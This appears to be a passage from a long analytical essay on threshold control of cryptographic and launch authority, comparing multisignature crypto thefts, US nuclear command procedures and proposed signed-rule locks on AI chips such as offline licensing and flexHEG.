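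Bribery also limits what a quorum can safely protect. If each holder would sell a signature for $100,000, bribing a quorum of three costs $300,000, and a key worth much more than that is a tempting target. White reports in *Projects on the defunct Neutron chain lose $1.8 million to governance attack* that someone spent $20,200 on voting tokens and won control of programs that held $9.5 million. Neutron was already being wound down, so votes were cheap while the programs still held valuable assets. Token owners, rather than a quorum of keyholders, voted on control of these programs, but the same problem could affect keys. Keyholders may also lose interest in a project or leave the organisation that appointed them long before their keys stop working.

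### Deceived holders

The cryptocurrency exchange Bybit kept a large reserve in a multisignature wallet. In February 2025, three genuine signers approved what looked like a routine transfer but actually changed the program that controlled the wallet. The attackers then took more than 400,000 ether, worth about $1.5 billion. Bybit said the attack had "masked the signing interface" (quoted in Schneier, 2025, *North Korean Hackers Steal $1.5B in Cryptocurrency*).

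Safe, which supplied the wallet software, at first found no sign of a break-in. Investigators later established that intruders had compromised a Safe developer's computer and altered the web page that Bybit's signers used. The signers had separate keys, but they all relied on that page to see what they were approving. Their hardware devices showed only technical data that few people could interpret.

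The attackers who took about $285 million from Drift, a trading service on the Solana blockchain, also used genuine approvals. Any two of the five council members could change Drift's rules. According to BlockSec (2026), the attackers used phishing or misleading requests to get two members to sign harmful transactions in advance. A Solana transaction normally expires soon after someone signs it, but an optional feature can keep it valid indefinitely. The attackers could therefore collect signatures over several days and use them together on 1 April 2026.

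The most instructive case of 2026 is probably Liquid, a network for moving bitcoin privately, because none of its signers lost a key or misread a request. Liquid keeps customers' bitcoin in a wallet that needs 11 of 15 signatures, and issues a token for each bitcoin. It hides transaction amounts using Pedersen's method for disguising published values, which still lets its computers check that the amounts balance.

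This check isn't enough, as Narula (2026) shows. Someone could spend 10 tokens and create two outputs, one of −4,000 and one of 4,010. The totals balance, and the spender can abandon the negative output and keep the other. Each transaction therefore also needs a proof that no amount is negative. Checking these proofs is slow, so Liquid's software stored the results for reuse, and an error in the stored results let an attacker bypass the proof check.

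In September 2026 the attacker created about 4,000 unbacked tokens and exchanged them for real bitcoin worth about $320 million. Before signing, each signer's software checked that the withdrawal destroyed the right number of tokens and sent the bitcoin to an approved address, and the withdrawal passed both checks. defiprime's *Liquid Network* notes that all the checks, including those in the signing hardware, tested whether the withdrawal was authorised. None tested whether real bitcoin backed the tokens. The attacker claimed good intentions and returned 3,400 bitcoin, but Gizmodo reports that they kept about $47 million.

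Narula concludes that even 100,000 signers would not have made Liquid meaningfully safer. However, some computers were apparently running older versions of the software without the error, and the network split over the false transaction. This suggests that a mix of software among the signers could have helped. If five of the fifteen signers had used unaffected software and refused to sign, the other ten would have been one signature short.

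| Case | Rule | Loss | Would a higher threshold have helped? |
|---|---|---|---|
| DigiNotar, 2011 | Smart cards to activate keys | At least 531 false certificates, and the company | No, because the keys were already active |
| Ronin, 2022 | 5-of-9 | About $625 million | Yes, because the attacker would have had to break into more organisations |
| Bybit, 2025 | Three signers | About $1.5 billion | Not if the extra signers had used the same web page |
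| Drift, 2026 | 2-of-5 | About $285 million | Somewhat, because the attacker would have had to deceive more people |
| Liquid, 2026 | 11-of-15 | About $320 million, most of it returned | Only if enough signers had used unaffected software |
| Chainflip, 2026 | 100-of-150 | About $12.6 million | Probably not, if the flaw affected every validator |

### Remedies, and how well they have worked

**Independent display.** Signers can check a transaction on a second device that gets its data and software from a different source. The words that Verisign's representative reads aloud at a root signing ceremony serve this purpose, because they come from Verisign's own copy of the file. At Bybit, a second program that decoded the transaction could have revealed that it changed the wallet's software. But that is a judgement made in hindsight, and it doesn't show how often busy signers would notice a discrepancy.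 A better display would not have helped at Liquid, where the withdrawal request was accurate. Liquid's signers needed a separate check that the network had not issued tokens for more bitcoin than it held.

**Delays.** A waiting period between approval and execution gives others time to object. Drift had no delay when it was robbed. According to Blockaid, which sells transaction screening, a reorganisation of the council five days before the theft had left the delay at zero seconds. On Neutron, operators paused the network soon after the vote, before the attacker could move everything out, which limited the loss to $1.8 million of the $9.5 million at risk. Having time to react clearly helped, though the pause was an emergency decision rather than a built-in delay.

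A delay is useful only if somebody is watching. Ronin took six days to discover its theft, and only because a user couldn't withdraw 5,000 ether. At Chainflip, an automated monitor detected the first theft within eight minutes, but it was still being tested and had given false alarms, so its warning went to a channel that nobody acted on. A person raised the alarm 52 minutes later. Onchain Diary's *Chainflip* records that the operators suspended the Ethereum vault at 10:00, almost three hours after the attacker had emptied it, so a three-hour delay would have been just long enough to save that money.

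**Spending limits.** Ronin added a withdrawal limit after 2022. The bridge failed again in August 2024, when a faulty upgrade set the required number of votes to zero, so any signature was enough, according to Three Sigma's *Introduction to Ronin Network Bridge*. The Block's *Ronin bridge pauses amid $11.8 million outflow to MEV bot white hats* (2024) reports that outsiders withdrew about 4,000 ether and 2 million digital dollars, the most the bridge allowed in a single transaction. The bridge held more than $850 million at the time. Ronin credited the limit with preventing further damage.

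This is the best evidence in these cases that a remedy worked, but the outsiders were well-meaning and returned the money. A determined thief might have made many withdrawals, because the limit applied to each transaction and Ronin took about 40 minutes to pause the bridge. A limit on the total per hour or per day would be stronger. The quorum must also be unable to remove the limit immediately. QuillAudits reports that Drift's attacker removed the withdrawal limits after taking control. For the domain name root, the 21-day validity of each signature is a similar limit, though someone who controls the KSK can sign again.

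**Rotation.** Replacing holders or keys can make an attacker start again. Drift replaced four of its five council members on 27 March, but by 30 March the attacker had usable approvals from two members of the new council. Even frequent rotation does little against someone who can take enough shares at once. Chainflip changed its vault key every three days, according to White's *Chainflip loses $12 million to apparent key compromise*, but the first theft came less than 20 hours after the attacker registered.

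Replacing a key also doesn't protect anything that still accepts the old one. Chainflip had replaced its keys by 08:22, but about three hours later the attacker used the stolen key to take another 10 bitcoin. Ronin's forgotten permission shows that owners need to cancel old access as well as change the key holders.

### Deadlock and lost shares

In November 2025 the International Association for Cryptologic Research had to annul its election. Three trustees each held a share of the key that decrypted the votes, and decryption required all three shares. One trustee irretrievably lost theirs, so nobody could produce the result. The association reran the election and adopted a 2-of-3 threshold.

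If each trustee independently has a 10% chance of being unable to take part, a 3-of-3 rule fails 27% of the time and a 2-of-3 rule fails 2.8% of the time. However, the 2-of-3 rule also lets any two trustees read votes early. If each trustee has a 5% chance of being compromised, the risk of early reading rises from about 0.01% to 0.7%. Repeating an election is also much easier than replacing a signing root.

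Holders can also cause a deadlock on purpose. Under a 5-of-7 rule, three of them can refuse to sign until the others agree to a demand. A lower threshold makes this harder but makes misuse easier, so an owner may prefer to keep the threshold and arrange in advance how to replace a holder.

The annual check on ICANN's share holders and Sigstore's frequent signings help reveal individual losses in time, but they don't protect against a single failure that affects every holder. In November 2017 someone, apparently by accident, disabled a program that several hundred Ethereum multisignature wallets relied on. The wallets held more than 500,000 ether, worth about $150 million at the time. Their owners still had all their keys but could no longer move the money.

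Some owners keep an emergency route with a lower threshold. Liquid has three emergency keys, and any two can move bitcoin that has stayed in the wallet beyond a set time. This protects customers if five or more of the fifteen regular signers disappear. But if an attacker has a 5% chance of obtaining each key, the chance of obtaining two of three is about 0.7%, compared with about one in 200 billion for eleven of fifteen.

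In June 2020, Liquid's emergency route opened when nobody needed it. CoinDesk reported that for about an hour, the emergency keyholders could have taken about $8 million in bitcoin that had waited too long in a queue. The regular signers then moved it as usual, and nobody lost any money. Blockstream, which develops Liquid, blamed a known mismatch between the time limits in the signing hardware and those in the signers' software.

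## How military practice divides nuclear codes and launch authority

Minuteman missiles, the land-based part of the US nuclear force, have a fallback that lowers the threshold after a delay, as Liquid's emergency keys do. A launch normally takes votes from two underground control centres. If only one centre votes, a timer starts, and the missiles launch when it runs out unless another centre cancels. The fallback makes a launch possible even if an attack has destroyed most of the centres.

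The armed forces control nuclear launches with several mechanisms, each of which protects against a different risk. Films usually show only one of them, two officers turning keys. Some of the mechanisms resemble the controls on a signing root, but the decision to launch belongs to one person.

### Two people near a weapon or a key

Under the two-person rule, nobody may be alone with a nuclear weapon or certain critical parts of one. The rule is meant to prevent a lone individual from performing an incorrect act or an unauthorised procedure, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Instruction 91-104* (2013). Both people must have passed a continuing reliability check, be trained for the task, and be able to spot a wrong step promptly. A violation occurs as soon as a lone person in a restricted zone has the *opportunity* to tamper, even if they touch nothing. The instruction makes an exception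 for emergencies that immediately threaten people or the weapon's security, but not for war exercises.

The two-person rule is dual control without split knowledge. Both people may know everything about the weapon, and each is there to watch the other. Dividing a secret between them would not replace this supervision, because someone with a screwdriver can damage a weapon without knowing any code.

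Two-person integrity applies the same idea to cryptographic material, such as the most sensitive keys that armed forces use to encrypt messages. At least two authorised people must be present whenever anyone handles the material, and it is stored behind two locks so that no one can reach it alone. This too is dual control, because the key stays whole. An inspection would reveal a missing warhead, but it may not reveal that someone has photographed a key and left it in place.

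According to Robert Pedersen of Sandia National Laboratories, in *Two Person Control* (2017), two-person control began in finance, and two robberies show its main weakness. At the Brink's-Mat warehouse near Heathrow in 1983, two guards each knew part of the vault's combination. An insider identified them to the robbers, who poured a flammable liquid over both. The guards gave in, and the robbers left with three tons of gold. In Belfast in 2004, robbers held the families of two Northern Bank officials who had keys to the vault, and forced the officials to hand over £26.5 million. The Brink's-Mat vault had split knowledge as well as dual control, but neither helps much against an attacker who can threaten both holders at once.

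### Codes that come from somewhere else

A permissive action link is a lock built into a weapon that prevents anyone from arming or firing it without the right code. U.S. Air Force doctrine lists these locks separately from the two-person concept. Two guards who conspire can defeat the two-person concept, but they still need the code to arm or fire the weapon.

A command could divide such a code by giving each of two officers half the digits. As with the safe combination divided between two colleagues, this isn't split knowledge in the strictest sense, but a lock that allows only a few wrong attempts can make up for the difference.

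The better documented American method is to keep the whole code away from the people with the weapons. According to Bruce Blair (2015), a former Minuteman launch officer who became a leading critic of US launch procedures, crews could unlock their own missiles until 1977 because the code was in the control centre. The Strategic Air Command, which ran the missile force, then wanted to save money by employing fewer crews. Each crew would be on duty more often, so the command decided to let one officer nap while the other kept watch. Because that relaxed the two-person rule, the command removed the code from the centres as a replacement safeguard and arranged to send it with the launch order.

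Since then, the crew has had the launch switches but not the code. Higher command has the code but depends on the crew or a backup aircraft to launch. This is dual control between two levels of a hierarchy, but not split knowledge, because higher command knows the entire code.

Missile submarines took longer to change because their crews might lose radio contact in a war. Crews kept some technical ability to launch without outside contact until 1997, according to *All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025), a history of launch authority written for the Federation of American Scientists.

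Such protections weaken when people are careless. Blair says the code before 1977 was eight zeros, which the Air Force denies, and President Clinton reportedly mislaid his identification code for months. Air & Space Forces Magazine relays reports that twice in 2013 crews deliberately left a centre's blast door open while one officer slept, although the rules require both officers to be awake whenever it is open.

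### Sealed authenticators

A crew must also check that an order is genuine. Each centre keeps a card of codes, called the sealed authenticator, which the crew compares with the codes in the order. In a Minuteman centre, the card is in a steel safe with two padlocks, and each officer knows the combination to only one. Opening the safe therefore requires both officers, a 2-of-2 threshold, but the codes on the card are not split into shares.

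Like the numbered bags at a root signing ceremony, the seal on an authenticator shows whether anyone has opened it. The seal matters more here because the authenticator is a shared secret. A thief who reads it has part of what is needed to forge an order, whereas copying a public key gains a thief nothing.

### Launch votes

A Minuteman squadron has 50 missiles and five control centres, each with a crew of two. Both officers must act together to vote for a launch. According to the National Park Service, the two switches at Delta One, a retired centre in South Dakota, were 12 feet apart so that one person could not turn both. Crews must now turn a key and three switches simultaneously, according to Wiese's Air Force article *The myth of the big red button*.

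Launching the missiles requires votes from two of the five crews (a 2-of-5 threshold), and each crew's vote requires both of its officers (2-of-2). A launch therefore takes at least four of the ten officers, including both members of two crews.

Knight-Boyle writes that a launch would go ahead even if six officers refused. That is true if the six make up three whole crews. But four refusals, one in each of four crews, would stop the normal procedure because only one crew could still vote.

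We can use the binomial model to calculate the effect of the pairing, again assuming that each officer has a 5% chance of being compromised and a 10% chance of being unavailable, all independently.

| Votes needed | Chance of misuse | Chance of a blocked launch |
|---|---|---|
| Any four of ten officers | 0.10% | 0.0009% |
| Two complete crews out of five | 0.006% | 0.55% |
| One complete crew out of five | 1.2% | 0.025% |

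Requiring complete crews makes misuse about 17 times less likely than a plain 4-of-10 rule, but it makes a blocked launch about 600 times more likely. These figures cover only the votes, not the unlock code that conspirators have also needed since 1977.

The Air Force has other ways to launch missiles if a crew won't act. Wiese writes that several centres together can override one that tries to prevent an authorised launch, and that a command aircraft can launch the missiles by radio if every crew in the field is compromised. The underground crews therefore can't block a launch even if they all refuse to take part.

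Voting also doesn't protect against a convincing false order. Each crew may be honest independently of the others, but they all check the same kind of message against the same kind of card. One good forgery would deceive all five, as one altered web page deceived all of Bybit's signers. Department of Defense rules call for measures against unauthorised arming or launch "by physical or digital means", and protection against digital means is becoming more important. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) describes a command network of perhaps 250 separate systems, many of which the Pentagon is now replacing. Knight-Boyle expects the new equipment to be more exposed to cyberattack than the old, which had no internet connection.

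### One order, from the president to the missile

Knight-Boyle's account makes it possible to follow an order to launch land-based missiles and count the people each step requires.

1. **Decision: one person.** The president chooses a plan, usually from a book of prepared options that a military aide carries. The president may consult advisers but doesn't need their agreement.
2. **Identification: one person.** The president reads a code from a plastic card, known as the biscuit, to a command centre, normally the one in the Pentagon. This code shows who is speaking. It doesn't unlock any weapon.
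3. **Transmission: the command centre's staff.** They turn the order into an encrypted message of about 150 characters with the plan, the launch time, authentication codes and unlock codes. This can take as little as a minute. Several people are involved, but no rule gives them a vote.
4. **Authentication: two people in each centre.** The crew opens the safe and compares the codes.
5. **Unlocking: two people in each centre.** The crew enters the plan number and the unlock code from the message.
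6. **Launch: normally four people.** Two crews vote at the appointed time.

The missiles can leave their silos two minutes after the crews receive the order, and nobody can recall them. On a submarine, the captain and the executive officer open a safe to get the firing key. Four officers reportedly take part in the launch, and the missiles are ready after about 15 minutes.

Dual control begins only after the president has decided to launch. The crews check that the order came from the president, just as a DNS resolver checks that a signature came from the right key. Neither check shows whether the decision was a good one. Launch officers underground don't know whether the country is under attack, so they have no basis for judging whether the order is lawful.

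The senior officers at the command centre and the head of Strategic Command, which runs the nuclear forces, are the people who could judge a launch order. Robert Kehler, a former head of Strategic Command, told Knight-Boyle that officers who received an unexpected order would ask questions and call in advisers, and that they have a legal duty to refuse an illegal order. The political scientist Peter Feaver has testified that the president would need many people's cooperation, and that their questions would slow the process. This offers some protection in peacetime but much less in a war, when the law allows a president far more and there may be only minutes to decide.

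The officers around a president also don't form a threshold, because nobody can say how many of them would have to refuse before a launch was blocked, whereas the number of Sigstore keyholders who must refuse to block signing is known. The Congressional Research Service states that military leaders may advise the president but must then transmit and implement the order. In 1974 Defense Secretary James Schlesinger, worried about President Nixon's state of mind, told officers to check any launch order with him or the secretary of state. General Mark Milley gave a similar instruction near the end of Donald Trump's first term. Knight-Boyle points out that the officers would not have been obliged to comply with either man.

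### Always and never

Nuclear planners want weapons that always work when the president orders their use and never work otherwise. Feaver named this the always/never dilemma, because measures that help meet one goal tend to hinder the other. Locks, codes and extra votes make an unauthorised launch harder, but each could also fail and block a genuine order. Feaver and Geers, in *When the Urgency of Time and Circumstances Clearly Does Not Permit* (2017), add a third demand, that civilians control nuclear weapons more closely than any other weapons.

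At first, preventing unauthorized use ("never") took priority over ensuring that the bombs could be used when ordered ("always"). The day after the bombing of Nagasaki, the Army's chief of staff wrote that the next bomb was "not to be released over Japan without express authority from the President". Early bombs had no locks, so anyone who had one could set it off. A 1946 law gave custody of the bombs to a civilian commission. The military had the aircraft, so neither could carry out an attack alone. President Truman refused to hand the bombs over to the military in 1948, saying he didn't want "some dashing lieutenant colonel" to decide when to drop one. This arrangement was slow, but the bomber force needed about 40 days to get ready for war anyway.

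Once the Soviet Union had nuclear weapons, planners feared that a surprise attack would kill the president or cut communications before anyone could give an order. President Eisenhower responded with predelegation, which gave commanders advance permission to use nuclear weapons in specified circumstances. The first instructions, in 1956, covered air defence. By 1959 some commanders could respond to a major attack if they had no time or means to reach the president. Feaver and Geers count up to seven commanders with such authority between the Eisenhower and Ford administrations. Counting the president, any one of up to eight people could authorise nuclear use, a 1-of-8 threshold, and only the commanders' obedience kept them within the written conditions.

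Predelegation cost almost nothing compared with communications that could survive a nuclear war, and it kept legal authority with the president, who could make the conditions as narrow as they liked. But as Feaver and Geers explain, a commander who has to act when cut off from Washington must already have everything needed for a valid order, including the codes and equipment. The same commander can therefore make an unauthorised order look genuine to everyone below. In 1961 McGeorge Bundy, President Kennedy's national security adviser, warned that a subordinate facing a Russian attack "could start the thermonuclear holocaust on his own initiative". Arceneaux argues more generally that states which delegate early in a crisis make escalation more likely.

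Until 1968, the instructions called for a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China if the president died or disappeared during an attack. President Johnson narrowed them that year. Better warning and communications later made delegation less necessary. Knight-Boyle reports that the last formal delegation appears to have ended in 1992, but Feaver and Geers wrote in 2017 that the public doesn't know whether any remains.

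The single-vote timer is a more careful compromise. It moves the system from the second row of the table to the third, which cuts the chance of a blocked launch from 0.55% to 0.025% but raises the chance that enough officers are compromised from 0.006% to 1.2%. In peacetime, the delay reduces the second risk because four other crews can notice the vote and cancel it. If an attack destroys the other centres, nobody is left to cancel, and the lone crew's vote succeeds. Under the timer, silence from the other crews therefore permits a launch instead of blocking it. This is safe only if they are silent because they are dead, not because someone has cut their cables, so the outside unlock code is still essential.

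A second fallback covers crews that don't respond at all. The War Zone's *No, The United States Doesn’t Have An Automatic “Dead Hand” Trigger* describes a prompt that crews must answer every six hours. If they don't reply within ten minutes, the missiles begin accepting commands from an aircraft. The aircraft must still send a valid code to launch them.

### What follows from purpose, and what from habit

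ICANN faces a similar dilemma with the root of the domain name system, since it must be able to sign every quarter and nobody else should ever be able to. It handles this very differently from the military.

| | Domain name root | US nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Number needed | At least seven to reach and activate a device, three of them volunteers | One to decide, and normally four to launch land-based missiles |
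| Who picks the holders | ICANN, which chooses the volunteers from outside its own staff | Voters choose the president, and the services select and screen the crews |
| Secrecy | Procedures, scripts and footage are public, and the private key is secret | The outline is public, but codes, war plans and detailed security rules are secret |
| Time allowed | Weeks | Less than ten minutes for the president during a missile attack |
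| Recovery from loss | Spare devices and backups, or a new trust anchor that takes months or years to spread | New codes, successors to the president, and backup command posts, but no recall after launch |
| Outside evidence | Live video, logs, audits and published signatures | Official descriptions, declassified papers and occasional leaks |

Several of these differences arise because the two systems serve different purposes. Launch decisions are more urgent than key ceremonies, since missiles cross the world in about half an hour, while a failed lock in El Segundo delayed a ceremony by four days without harming anyone. An enemy may also try to kill every holder of launch authority at once, so the armed forces have backup aircraft and a line of successors, whereas ICANN plans for disruptions such as closed airports and broken safes.

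The two systems also differ in who has to accept the key. The US government owns its missiles and can install new codes in them without asking anyone. ICANN has to persuade the operators of resolvers it doesn't own to accept its key, which is partly why it films its ceremonies. A military command would gain much less from the same openness.

It is harder to explain the president's sole authority by its purpose. The usual defence is speed, since a president who had to find a second person might lose the land-based missiles before the two agreed on a response. That argument applies only when an attack is already on its way, because the United States can choose the moment if it is the first to use nuclear weapons. Truman took control to prevent use, and the case for speed came later. Kennedy said in 1962 that there was no logical reason for the president to have this decision and that history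 "had given him this power."

Requiring a second person to consent to first use would bring the decision closer to the dual control that already applies to everyone below the president. The Council on Foreign Relations notes that earlier reforms were meant to stop rogue commanders, while current proposals are meant to prevent an unwise first strike. Defenders of the present rule can argue that allies rely on the threat of American first use, and that a known veto would make that threat less believable. It may also be hard to tell first use from retaliation when the warning of an attack is uncertain. These are reasons to draft such a rule carefully, but they don't show that one person should decide alone.

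The ten-minute limit is partly a choice, because it comes from the option to launch on warning, before enemy warheads arrive. That option matters most for missiles in fixed silos, since submarines at sea can wait. Blair (2020), in *Loose cannons*, proposed giving up both first use and launch on warning, and building a command system that could survive an attack and respond afterwards. A president would then have time to consult others, which would make a threshold above one practical. The objection is that an enemy might be tempted to strike the silos if it expected the missiles to still be inside.

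The domain name root has habits too. Nothing in its purpose requires ICANN to choose the volunteers from such a small professional circle.

### Secrecy and publicity

Secrecy protects the people and equipment as well as the codes. The Brink's-Mat robbers succeeded because an insider told them whom to threaten and how the alarm worked. An enemy who knew exactly which aircraft, radio links and officers could carry an order would know what to destroy, and one who knew the length of the single-vote timer would know how long to keep the other centres silent. Feaver and Geers argue that revealing some of a predelegation policy helps to deter an attack, but revealing too much helps the enemy defeat it. This is presumably why the Department of Defense's *DoD Manual S-5210.41, Volume 1* (2016), on the security of nuclear weapons, is public only with passages removed.

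Cryptographers would say that a good design stays secure even when an opponent knows everything except the keys. The Air Force already tells the public that a launch takes two votes and that aircraft can take over from the launch crews, and this openness has apparently done no harm. The principle works well for codes, which the owner can change in a day, but less well for buried cables and fixed silos, which can't be moved once an enemy has found a weakness.

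The case for publicity rests on the problems that secrecy has hidden. Blair writes that crews slept on duty for years in breach of the two-person rule while the Air Force ignored it, and that a document the Air Force prepared for Congress left out the change of 1977. A list of nearly 1,500 reportable incidents with Air Force nuclear weapons between 2009 and 2013, ranging from mechanical faults to deliberate breaches of safety rules, was released only after a freedom of information request. The National Security Archive (2019) describes a study by Blair that officials classified so highly that nobody can now locate it, so even its intended readers cannot use its warning.

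Defenders of secrecy can reply that inspectors and members of Congress with security clearances can examine these problems without informing an enemy. That is true if they receive a full account, but Blair complains that they didn't. A better reply is that publicity is useful only to people who can act on it. Citizens who distrust the launch procedure can't opt out of a war the way a resolver operator who distrusts a ceremony can decline to install the key. Citizens can still press for different rules. In a poll that Knight-Boyle cites, 61% of Americans were uncomfortable with sole authority, and they could form that opinion only because the rule is public.

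Much of the disagreement is about when to release information. ICANN keeps its future signatures secret while a thief could use them, then publishes them. The armed forces could similarly set a fixed date for releasing incident reports and retired procedures after the fault has been repaired or the equipment replaced. The history of the 1977 change was declassified long after the old panels were gone.

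## Keys that control the rules on AI chips

Several researchers have proposed a lock for AI chips, the specialised processors that companies connect by the thousand to train and run AI models. It would resemble a permissive action link, which prevents the people guarding a nuclear weapon from using it until someone elsewhere sends a code. A chip would work only while it had a current licence, or only under rules that an agreed group had signed. It would check the signatures with public keys stored inside it, which would be its trust anchors. The matching private keys would form a new signing root, because no higher key could overrule them.

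Chips are a convenient place for such a lock because nobody can copy them over the internet and only a few companies make them. According to *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), high-end data-centre AI chips made up less than 0.00025% of all chips produced as of 2023. Rules for these chips could therefore leave almost every other device unaffected.

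### Proofs, licences and flexible rules

*Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) proposes the strictest version, which it calls provably compliant hardware. This hardware would run only programs that came with a mathematical proof that they met a specification. Finding such a proof can be very hard, but checking one is easy, and one existing checker takes only 300 lines of code. An AI system could write both the program and the proof, and people wouldn't have to trust the AI as long as they controlled the checker.

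The proof would show that the program met its specification, but not that the specification ruled out everything harmful, so it matters who writes the specification. Tegmark and Omohundro suggest that higher-level rules could define a voting procedure for changing a specification. They also warn that giving small groups too much power makes them targets for persuasion, bribery and blackmail, and this would presumably apply to the voters too.

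Petrie (2024) worked out a simpler mechanism, called offline licensing, in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*. A regulator signs a small file that names one chip and gives it a licence number and a computing allowance, measured in clock cycles. Petrie's example allows 10<sup>15</sup> cycles, which would last just under six days on a chip running at two billion cycles a second. The chip checks the signature, checks that the licence number is higher than any it has used, and records the number. It then counts down its allowance and stops at zero until it receives another licence.

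A command to stop would be less reliable than a licence. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) point out in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* that the owner controls what reaches the chip and could block the command. The owner gains nothing by blocking a licence.

The record of used licences is a weak point, because an owner who could erase it could use one licence forever. Petrie suggests recording licences in permanent fuses, but a chip may have only tens or hundreds of spare bits. If each licence lasted six days and used one bit, 100 bits would run out after 600 days. Longer licences would solve this, but a regulator who wanted to stop a chip would have to wait longer for its licence to expire.

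In Petrie's design, the regulator's public key is part of the chip's firmware, which the chip accepts only if the manufacturer has signed it. The manufacturer's key is therefore the root of trust, because anyone who stole it could sign firmware that contained a different regulator's key or didn't check licences at all.

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs, would control what a chip does as well as whether it runs. An August 2024 memo, *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)*, outlined the idea, and three reports developed it in April 2025. A guarantee processor would sit beside the AI chip in a tamper-resistant enclosure and monitor the data entering and leaving the chip. It could sign statements about the chip's work, for example that training a model took less than a certain amount of computing. It could also enforce rules, such as refusing to continue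 a large training run until the model passes a test. According to Petrie and colleagues, anyone from the chip's owner to a quorum of states could have the power to set these rules.

### What exists in late 2026

Engineers have built some of the parts. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, checks that its firmware is authentic and can refuse older versions, according to a product brief that Petrie quotes. Petrie and Aarne mention a flexHEG prototype that measures a chip's power use. *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (Dorsey, 2026) reports demonstrations of location checks on H100s, in which a trusted server measures how long a chip takes to reply. Since no signal travels faster than light, a reply within 10 milliseconds shows that the chip is at most 1,500 km away.

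None of this gives a group of outsiders control over a chip's rules. Petrie and Aarne estimated that a version built into new chips would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace unrestricted chips in the most advanced AI development.

The closest legislation is the Chip Security Act, a US bill against smuggling chips to China. Within a year of becoming law, the version that a House committee passed in March 2026 would require exported chips to have a security mechanism for detecting illegal diversion (Rehman, 2026, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*). The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) lists audits, certificates from US companies and signals to a trusted server among the acceptable mechanisms.

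The Chip Security Act would not create a licensing root. CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, which supports the bill, quotes a clause saying that the bill doesn't require a kill switch or a mechanism that disables chips outside a permitted area. PolicyRisk's *Chip Security Act* says that under the Senate version, officials would spend up to a year studying tamper prevention and checks on what chips compute, and could then require further mechanisms.

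In July 2026, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026) reported that senators would add the bill to the annual defence bill. In mid-November they were still negotiating, and Rehman expected the final text in December. The chip industry's association has called the tracking requirements "potentially infeasible". However, a congressman said Nvidia's representatives told him the company could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

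### How a chip counts approvals

Petrie and Aarne give a short algorithm for updates that any m of n parties can approve. It is a multisignature rule in which the chip verifies the signatures.

1. The guarantee processor computes a hash of the proposed firmware.
2. It goes through the signatures supplied with the update, each labelled with a signer's name.
3. It skips any signer who isn't on its list or whom it has already counted.
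4. It checks each remaining signature with that signer's public key and adds the signer to the count if the signature is valid.
5. It accepts the update as soon as the count reaches m, and rejects it if the signatures run out first.

The algorithm counts names, not keys, so the owner of a key listed under two names would have two votes. Whoever prepares the list has to check for duplicate keys.

The processor must store the signers' public keys and the number of approvals each kind of update needs. None of this is secret, but nobody should be able to change it without approval. The processor also needs its own private key to prove to outsiders which rules it is running, and a reliable clock if those rules can expire.

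An update can change the list of signers or the number of approvals required. If five of seven signers can approve any update, they can remove the other two. Petrie and Aarne suggest different thresholds for different updates, for example a supermajority for changes to the whole system and a smaller majority for adjusting a number within an agreed range. Changes to the list of signers need an especially high threshold, because they determine who can approve later changes.

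The algorithm checks only that the old signers approved a new list. The Update Framework also requires signatures from the new keys, which shows that the new holders have them. Without this check, a list with mistyped keys could pass, and then nobody could sign the next update.

### What stops a return to old rules

The signatures on last year's firmware remain valid, so a signature check alone would still accept it. The chip therefore also stores a minimum version number in memory that can only count upwards, and rejects any older firmware. Petrie recommends checking that owners have raised this number, because a chip that still accepts an old version is exposed to any flaw in it.

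An owner could also never install new rules. Petrie and Aarne therefore propose that each licence state the oldest firmware version it works with. With three-month licences, an owner could ignore a new rule for up to three months. Shorter licences reduce the delay but make more work for owners. If the chip counts its own cycles instead of using a clock, an owner could leave it switched off and save the remaining allowance to use later under the old rules.

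### What the approvers would have to decide

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) starts with a simple arrangement in which a few major states or blocs must all sign every change to the rules. Each set of rules expires after a period such as three months.

Requiring consensus lets each approver block rules aimed at it, but it also lets the approver least worried about AI's dangers limit how strict the rules can be. Adding approvers makes agreement slower, so smaller states might share a single vote.

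With a supermajority rule, one state can't block a change that most others want, but the others can combine against it, for example by slowing down a type of chip used mainly by that state. Aarne and Petrie expect major states to insist on holding enough votes to block changes alone. They give this number as n − m, but blocking an m-of-n threshold takes n − m + 1 votes.

When the rules expire, a chip that has no newer ones could either stop working or revert to a more restrictive fallback ruleset. The fallback might allow any computation on a small group of chips, and particular AI models that the approvers had permanently declared safe. Aarne and Petrie compare it to a bill of rights, because later rules couldn't take these uses away. But the fallback might contain a loophole or allow a model that later turns out to be dangerous, and nobody could force owners to install a correction.

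States might also want limits on future rules, such as a ban on making chips report to the authorities. Petrie and colleagues think such limits are probably infeasible in early versions. Designers would have to define terms such as "backdoor" precisely enough for a machine to check, and put the limits in a layer of firmware that nobody could ever correct.

A simpler limit is to allow only changes that loosen the rules. Designers could achieve this in practice by making updates voluntary, since owners would install only the ones that gave them more freedom. But owners could then also refuse security fixes.

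### An example with four approvers

Suppose the approvers are the United States, China, the European Union and a group of smaller states that votes as one. Changes need all four signatures, and the current rules expire on 31 March. In February, every approver except the United States wants to halve the largest training run that a company can start without special permission. The United States refuses.

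The three can't impose the new limit. What happens on 31 March depends on how many signatures it takes to extend the current rules.

| Signatures needed for an extension | Who can keep the current rules | Who can let them expire by refusing |
|---|---|---|
| One | Any approver | Only all four together |
| Two | Any two | Any three |
| Three | Any three | Any two |
| Four | All four together | Any approver |

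If an extension takes two signatures, the United States needs one partner to keep the current rules. The other three could pressure the United States by all refusing to sign, but their own chips would stop too. With a fallback ruleset, data centres could keep running approved models after 31 March, but nobody could start a large training run.

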